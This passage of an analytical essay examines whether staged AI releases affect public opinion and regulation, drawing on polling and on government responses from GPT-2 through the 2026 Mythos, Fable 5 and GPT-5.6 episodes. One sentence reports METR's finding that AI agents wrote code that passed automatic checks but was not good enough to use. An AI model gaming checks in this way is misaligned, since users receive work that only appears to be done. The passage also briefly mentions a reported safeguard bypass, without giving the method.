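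Concern has barely moved since. It rose 2 points between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, a period that included both GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 2.5 points, so concern may not have changed at all.

Concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, which is what habituation would predict for a period of steady progress. In the made-up example of monthly releases, people who keep adjusting to steady progress remain alarmed, but their alarm levels off. AI became far more capable over those years, so a public that reacted to its absolute level of capability should have become much more concerned.

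The large jump to Mythos Preview should then have raised concern again, but it apparently didn't. Perhaps few people heard about a model they couldn't use, which would fit the idea that restricted release lowers pressure by giving people less to react to. Or the question may mostly measure a general attitude to technology in daily life, which new models hardly affect. Pew's figures are consistent with both explanations.

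Worry about jobs has changed more. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of employed Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

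The last Quinnipiac poll and a survey of 1,330 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) both came before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April. In the Annenberg survey, conducted from 17 February to 20 March, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Someone who compared only polls from before 2026 with polls from summer 2026 might attribute to Mythos Preview a rise in worry that had already begun.

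In a different survey series, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years (Gallup, 2026). Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

This looks more like habituation, in which people relax during a run of modest upgrades and react again in a year with a large jump. Pew's figures for the same years faintly follow the same pattern (52%, 51%, 50% and 52%), though the movements are too small to mean much. But Gallup found that the change was especially strong among young adults, who had also become more sceptical about businesses' use of AI and its effect on jobs. Semafor links the change to AI's spread through businesses and classrooms. People may have been reacting to AI in their own lives, and that exposure doesn't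 depend much on how companies stage the release of their best models.

Polls differ on which age group is most worried about AI. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, a higher share than among adults overall. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on advanced AI, asked likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks. Concern was the answer of 41% of those under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can find a technology exciting and still think it does more harm than good. But they show that it is risky to compare answers to one pollster's question before a release with answers to another's afterwards.

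Pew's June 2026 figure is also a baseline for judging the effect of the public warnings by AI company insiders that September. In another survey with the same wording and sample size, concern would have to reach about 55% before one could be fairly confident that it had risen.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans wanted AI regulation long before the first restricted release of 2026. In an August 2023 YouGov poll of US voters commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the week ending on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Majorities of both parties supported five AI regulation proposals that Congress was considering, although respondents also found some merit in the argument that regulation could harm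 innovation. Gallup also found majorities for government regulation and for independent testing in 2025.

After Mythos Preview, the AI Policy Institute asked about company self-regulation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the polling company Verasight did so in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and again in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
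|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | Same sample | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 points | Whom do rules proposed by AI companies mainly serve? | Companies 43%, the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |

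The first question is particularly relevant because the president had set up a voluntary review only eight days earlier, yet a large majority still preferred a compulsory one. The voluntary scheme had therefore not satisfied most voters, but it may still have reduced support for compulsory review, and many people had probably never heard of it.

Distrust is one reason voluntary restraint might do little to reduce demand for rules. Verasight found that Americans trusted the government to judge an AI model's safety twice as much as they trusted Anthropic, and Semafor reports that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In a nationally representative 2023 US survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. If that relationship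 is causal, a company could reduce demand for restrictions by earning trust, and a careful restricted release might help it do so.

Trust in AI companies may not cause opposition to restrictions, since people who like AI may both trust the companies and dislike restrictions. The relationship also depends on the question. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation" and found no significant link between the answers and trust in technology firms. People who trust a company may accept ordinary rules for it and still oppose a ban. In the same survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. This is some evidence against the view that familiarity makes people complacent, though it is also only a correlation.

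The wording of these questions can affect results more than any event between two polls. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute measured support for federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. When it offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them without AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing data centres with safety rules, 38% did. That 19-point difference within one survey is larger than the rise in concern that Pew measured after ChatGPT's release.

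The polls suggest that Americans' support for AI rules was high in 2023 and remained high after three years of staged releases. The 56% in 2023 wanted a federal agency, while the 65% in 2026 wanted compulsory review, so the nine-point difference doesn't show that support rose. If staging was meant to make Americans stop wanting AI rules, it had not done so by June 2026.

People can also support rules while doubting those who would enforce them. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had stayed about the same since 2023. Six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too fast. Voters who want rules but expect the government to write bad ones may not punish a politician who fails to pass any.

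### How much voters care

A legislator needs to know whether voters care enough about AI to act on their views. Suppose, as an invented example, that 65% of voters want an AI law and 22% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it. Backing the law would then win a candidate 1.3% of the electorate and opposing it would win 2.2%, so the candidate would gain more votes by opposing the law even though most voters want it.

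Polls give only indirect evidence about this. The 1,002 registered voters Fox News (2026) polled from 15 to 18 May 2026 largely agreed that AI regulation was needed, but split 51% to 49% over whether the US should coordinate with other countries. A month later, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

*AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also cites polls that show support for regulating AI. In a January 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. In another poll, which covered 40 industries, AI was the one Americans were most eager to regulate.

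All of these questions are easy to say yes to. People can agree that AI needs regulation without ranking it above the cost of living, and can expect an issue to become important to others without caring much about it themselves. Voters who say they prefer a candidate who wants AI rules might still reject that candidate over taxes. Better measures would include how often people name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem, and how many contact their representatives about it.

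If staged release reduces regulatory pressure through public opinion, it probably does so by making people less likely to think about AI when they vote. Most Americans already say they want rules, so a company has little hope of avoiding regulation by persuading them that AI is harmless. It would gain more if voters rarely thought about AI, and a long run of small upgrades could help with that even if support for regulation in polls didn't change.

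## How governments responded to releases from 2019 to 2025

Officials can also react to a release directly, whether or not voters care about it. OpenAI's releases between 2019 and 2025 varied a lot in how much they improved on earlier models and in how the company presented them. Some drew a far stronger official reaction than others.

### GPT-2: a public warning and two hearings

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, the post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, presented the model as dangerous. OpenAI asked governments to do more to monitor the progress and effects of AI, and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. VentureBeat reported that critics, including François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, called the warning a fear-mongering publicity stunt.

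No government restricted language models in response to GPT-2. The closest thing to an official reaction was a US congressional hearing on 13 June 2019, where Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified. But the transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), suggests that GPT-2 was a minor reason for the hearing. The chairman, Adam Schiff, traced his concern to Russian hacking in the 2016 election. He also cited a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, doctored without AI, that had recently drawn millions of views in 48 hours. He played clips of a cloned voice and faked faces, and mentioned text generators only in the last of three scenarios. Clark's opening statement didn't mention GPT-2 by name.

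Clark explained staged release in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019). He suspected that large-scale regulation would be worth considering as the technology evolved, but thought governments should focus for now on giving people better information about fake media. OpenAI had therefore warned about the technology without asking for rules on developers. Clark testified again on 26 June, at a hearing on the ethics of AI recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

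President Trump signed the first federal legislation on deepfakes on 20 December 2019 as part of a $738 billion defence bill, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* (2019) gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report on how foreign governments were using or might use deepfakes. It also defines "machine-generated text", which may reflect the influence of GPT-2. These duties applied to the government, so the companies that build models could carry on as before.

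### ChatGPT and GPT-4: a quiet launch and a busy year

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Some of the company's safety staff didn't realise it had launched.

ChatGPT was also a small technical step. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that it relied on technology that was nearly a year old. Its novelty was that anyone could talk to it for free. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a much larger technical advance. Soon afterwards, well-known researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in frontier research, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

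Governments did a great deal over the following months.

| Date | Official response | Other causes at work |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT goes offline there until 28 April | A leak of user data on 20 March, a lack of age checks, and an existing EU privacy law |
| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee questions Altman | The experts' warnings, and regret in Congress over its slowness on social media |
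| 30 October 2023 | A US executive order requires developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Voluntary commitments from July, and emergency powers that needed no new law |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain | The British government's wish to lead on AI safety |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act | The Act itself, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 |

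TIME credits the two releases with getting lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously. The timing makes that believable, but the releases influenced some of these responses more than others.

Italy's order concerned ChatGPT itself and addressed faults found through its use, as the theory about early experience predicts. Work on the EU's rules began before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI was already lobbying over the treatment of general-purpose systems in 2022, and on 6 December, six days after the launch, EU governments agreed on a position that covered those systems. They had almost certainly started drafting it before the launch. ChatGPT probably made the final rules stricter and more urgent, but Europe would have been debating general-purpose AI without it.

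The US executive order and the Bletchley summit both focused on frontier models, so they are harder to imagine without ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases also did much to bring about the Senate hearing. OpenAI's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, included a basic explanation of how language models predict text, which suggests that the subject was new to the senators. Altman told them that iterative deployment had helped bring people like them into the conversation.

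A second hearing, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed on 22 June, but Congress passed no general law on AI. The executive order was in force for less than fifteen months.

### o1 and o3: large advances that officials mostly ignored

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 as a new level of capability, and independent measurements support that description. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It found that the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the pace of progress nearly doubled starting in April 2024, a few months before o1.

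Governments reacted only slightly to these advances. The British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before its full release, but such testing was routine by then. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days after the first version of o1 came out, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, one month after OpenAI announced o3. Neither decision was a response to the models, since California's legislative calendar set the date of the veto and the revocation resulted from an election, but the advances did not visibly hinder either one.

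One likely reason is that outsiders couldn't see the improvement. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the biggest gains were in mathematics and programming, where only specialists could appreciate them. Someone who used ChatGPT to write emails had little reason to notice. In 2022, most people had never used anything like ChatGPT, so even an ordinary conversation with it was startling.

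The one reasoning model officials did notice was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-5*, calls it a good model but substantially behind the frontier. It nevertheless caused a panic about China catching up, and its Chinese origin and low price alarmed people more than its abilities did. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app within days, and seven US senators were still asking the Commerce Department about the company's models that August.

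### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, people had been using the name for more than two years to speculate about the next generation of AI. Altman raised expectations further by telling journalists that talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to a "PhD level expert in any topic" and calling it a significant step towards AGI (Fortune, 2025).

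GPT-5 didn't stand out from its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the next day, reported that it performed about as well as o3 on several coding tests and barely beat Anthropic's newest model on another. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, GPT-5 scored 10% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. Even so, Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks it first overall among the 136 models the group was tracking at the time.

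The launch of GPT-5 went badly too. GPT-5 passed each request to one of several models, and the software that chose between them broke. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, set tight limits on use and changed the chatbot's personality, which many users disliked. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

The name GPT-5 suggested another large increase in computing. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before in the first and largest phase of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue this pattern. OpenAI instead used less computing than it had for GPT-4.5 because, as Epoch AI explains, it was concentrating on the later phase of training. Altman also gave a commercial reason, saying that OpenAI could have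 built another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it.

A reader commenting on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that OpenAI might have released a modest model partly for another reason, to avoid alarming the public while it developed better ones. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to an expert in every subject counts against this, since a company that wanted a quiet release would probably have avoided such a claim. The shortage of chips is also a good enough explanation for a cheap, efficient model.

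### What the White House made of it

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in a long post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full. Sacks wrote that the leading models scored about the same on tests and that companies kept overtaking one another, whereas people worried about AI had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become superintelligent. He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five American companies were competing hard and none had a monopoly. He also thought that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI, because models still needed people to give them goals and check their work.

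Sacks's post refers to "the latest releases" without naming GPT-5. He wrote that quality and price were improving strongly, not that progress had stalled, and he warned that the race could change. His evidence counts against the idea that a single company would pull far ahead of the others. It has much less bearing on how fast AI as a whole was improving, because five companies can stay level with one another while all advancing quickly.

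His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Outside government, newspapers and magazines also asked whether AI had hit a wall. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman no longer found the term "AGI" useful, after writing in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

### The gap between progress and perception

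Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues that the launch led most people, including policymakers in Washington, to conclude wrongly that AI was slowing down. They expected a new number to mean a much bigger model, but GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI would previously have given a name like 4.5, and it was only a little better than its rivals. By this account, the launch undid some of what OpenAI's earlier releases had done to show policymakers how fast AI was moving.

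Mowshowitz called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because a faulty launch and an overambitious name had made people underrate GPT-5 in August, whereas a low price, a good app and lucky timing had made them overrate R1 in January. He quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

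The measurements support Transformer and Mowshowitz. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The limit was nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the increases as 36-fold and 25-fold, which makes the second look smaller. But OpenAI also took less time over it. Dividing the months between releases by the number of doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the increase) gives a fairer comparison:

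| Step | Increase in task length | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36× | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25× | 29 | 6.2 |

So the pace was about the same or slightly faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also found signs that these abilities had recently grown faster than the long-term trend.

Some of the evidence for a slowdown came from tests that had become too easy. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4 scored 67%, so GPT-5 could gain at most 33 points. On a harder coding test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

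Sceptics had some better evidence. In the same months, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had sped them up. It also found that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic checks but wasn't good enough for people to use. These results were a reason to doubt how much the test scores meant in practice, but not to think that progress had stopped. Models kept improving, and GPT-5 now ranks 71st on Epoch AI's index with a score of 150, while the best model scores 173.

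The explanation for the disappointment with GPT-5 that is most relevant to staged release is that OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in earlier models. On the same index, o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, o1 143 in December, o3 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5 150 in August. That is a gain of 13 points in eleven months, of which GPT-5 added only three. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases, not to a slowdown. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* likewise argues that progress over the whole period felt slower because each step was smaller.

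In arguing for iterative deployment, Altman expected people to notice each small step and prepare. By August 2025, many seem to have been comparing each model only with the last one, which is a problem for his argument.

### Did any policy change?

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* claims that the false story affected policy. Its main example is President Trump's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which it places shortly after Sacks's post. But the administration had told Nvidia in July that it would grant the licences, and *GPT-5 is no slowdown* already mentions a backlog of applications that was delaying H20 shipments. The new development after GPT-5 was a deal for the government to take 15% of the revenue, which disappointment with GPT-5 doesn't explain.

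Mowshowitz himself rejected the stronger version of the argument. He thought GPT-5 could mislead the government in future, but wrote that it was the administration's latest talking point and "changes nothing". He pointed out that the administration had put market share first for months.

Congress also had little momentum toward AI regulation that GPT-5's release could have stopped. On 1 July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and later that month the White House had published a plan that favoured light regulation. In a survey published around the time of the launch, only 22% of senior Washington lobbyists expected Congress to pass a federal AI framework that year. None of these positions visibly shifted in August. In late September two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was stricter than anything the White House wanted. Trump's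 executive order against state AI laws that December continued an effort that began before GPT-5.

The clearest test is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, 53 days after GPT-5's release. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had urged him in August to oppose it, and he could easily have cited GPT-5 as a reason to wait. Legislators did remove a requirement for outside audits from the bill in early September, which a defender of the perception-gap argument could cite in reply. But technology companies had long fought such audits, so their lobbying is enough to explain the removal.

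GPT-5 may still have had an effect even though California passed SB 53. Transformer's argument was about Washington, and a more impressive model might have led California to pass a stronger law. Reassured officials may also not call hearings, which leaves no record. The record does contain a lasting change of tone. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

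A failed launch can also prompt calls for other kinds of regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece, argued that promising investors AGI without being able to deliver it came close to securities fraud. In the week after the launch, Congress was focused on a different AI problem. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta after Reuters revealed that the company's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

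### Few cases and many explanations

The way OpenAI presented its models doesn't predict what governments did.

| Release | How OpenAI presented it | Step as most people saw it | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Dangerous | Small, since few could try the full model | None |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | A low-key preview, then a major advance | Very large | Italy's temporary order, US reporting rules, EU rules on general-purpose models |
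| o1 and o3 | A new level of capability | Small | None that officials linked to the models |
| GPT-5 | A significant step towards AGI | Small | SB 53, which was already under way |

The size of the improvement that people could see fits governments' responses much better. This partly supports the view that a series of small upgrades lowers regulatory pressure. But there are only four episodes, counting ChatGPT and GPT-4 as one because nobody can separate the reactions to them, and only one of the four produced a burst of new rules.

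Any feature that belongs to just one episode has a one-in-four chance of matching that burst by luck. If five such features were each assigned to an episode at random, the chance of at least one match would be about 76% (1 − 0.75^5). The 2023 episode had many features of its own. It was most people's first experience of a capable chatbot, famous scientists were issuing warnings, the EU had a bill ready to amend, and the US and UK governments were interested in AI safety. By the time of o3, the US had a president who opposed most AI regulation.

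No government has faced the same model released in two different ways, so there is no control group, but different governments have faced the same release. Italy took ChatGPT offline in 2023, while other EU countries with the same privacy law left it running. Within two months of GPT-5's release, White House officials had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI and California had passed a law on frontier models. In both cases, the response depended heavily on who was in charge and what they already wanted to do.

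## How the US government responded to restricted releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration opposed most AI regulation. By the end of June it had asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, forced two other models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. These actions followed Anthropic's own decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so they are the best real-world test so far of whether a restricted release raises or lowers regulatory pressure.

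### From Mythos Preview to a cancelled signing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Anthropic offered to help federal, state and local government assess the risks. It had no plans to make the model generally available, but wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

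Shortly before the announcement, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. But Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that staff at the National Security Agency (NSA) were testing the model and that the White House was working on guidance to let agencies use it despite the label.

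Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access further. According to Transformer, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently feared that people would misuse the model's cyber abilities, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No law allowed the White House to block the expansion, so Anthropic could have refused, but that would have further damaged their relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

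Meanwhile, officials were drafting an executive order. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review before release compulsory. That requirement had probably been dropped by May, because BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences between the May draft and the order Trump signed, and neither concerns compulsory review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and it left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultations.

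Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says the worry was that the order could make American AI less competitive.

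### What the order does

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process for models with advanced cyber abilities:

1. Within 60 days, several agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
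2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, who use the early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

Developers can decline to take part in any of this. The order also rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing models.

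The order places the 30 days before a model's release to partners and sets no wait between that release and general sale, although several news reports described the 30 days as a review before public release. The order therefore assumes that a company with a model like Mythos Preview will restrict access to it first, as Anthropic had done.

The rest of the order is about cyber defence. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. He also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and prosecutors to give priority to crimes that use AI to break into computers. The review process does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

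President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, was compulsory. Companies had to report test results, including whether people could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. According to Axios, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, and Republicans and the industry called this an overreach. Trump's order is more ambitious in one respect, because the government gets to use the model itself and helps choose the first customers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) nevertheless presents the order as the opposite of Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

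The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that, before Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the order's novelty in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order added a role for the intelligence agencies and gave the government a say over who gets a model first.

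Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step, and OpenAI also asked for compulsory testing. The Decoder suspects that this request also had a commercial motive, since a compulsory review could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

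### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, the Department of Commerce reportedly tested Fable, and Anthropic was "not told not to deploy".

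Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to officials on an already scheduled call. According to Transformer's timeline, which draws on several news reports, the government then phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor but failed to persuade Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent or the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Trump then approved export controls. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the controls meant the company couldn't keep the model available, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the point.

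Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

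Anthropic complied but objected that other companies' models could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but an independent security expert also considered it minor. In the same statement, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was clear, fair, and set out in law.

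The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep the models from foreign nationals, the formal purpose of the controls.

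Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards, which also made them block more harmless requests. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. The order of 2 June had asked companies to give the government early access voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with officials on that order and might have agreed anyway, but it made these promises while a binding directive was keeping its best models off the market.

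Industry and government had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. A source told Axios that a shared standard might have prevented the export controls. Under Biden's order, the government had at least collected information on the subject. CAISI, the obvious body to set such a standard, had a budget of $15 million, but one estimate put its needs at $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

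### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been consulting the administration about GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that doing so was now normal for models that capable.

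The limited release began the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was below the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. It agreed to the limit because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

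Regulatory pressure caused the staged release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said openly that officials had asked for it and that it would have preferred not to stage the release. Someone who saw only the release dates could easily have mistaken the staging for a company strategy to placate officials.

After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that companies alone decided the timing. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and it kept technical staff in Washington to answer officials' questions. Jonathan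 Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

### What allies wanted

The export controls cut off customers in allied countries as completely as those in hostile ones. The directive barred foreign nationals, including most of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

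G7 leaders met at Évian in France a few days later, and Fable was a major topic. President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that the United States recognised the dangers of AI, but called the decision in some ways "strictly nationalist". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that democratic countries must have access. Leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted access" scheme to guarantee that their countries could use models like Mythos in future. Altman, who was there, urged governments not to leave their responsibilities to AI companies like his. Transformer reports that the controls created an opportunity for the French company Mistral, whose customers can run its models on their own computers, where the US government cannot restrict them.

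Restricting the models therefore produced pressure abroad, but much of it was for access rather than for rules. A foreign government that fears losing access to a model has a reason to negotiate with Washington or support a domestic developer, and may become less keen on a law that would slow that developer down. The allies did not get a quick answer about access. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations only, and in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

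### A secret framework and a slow Congress

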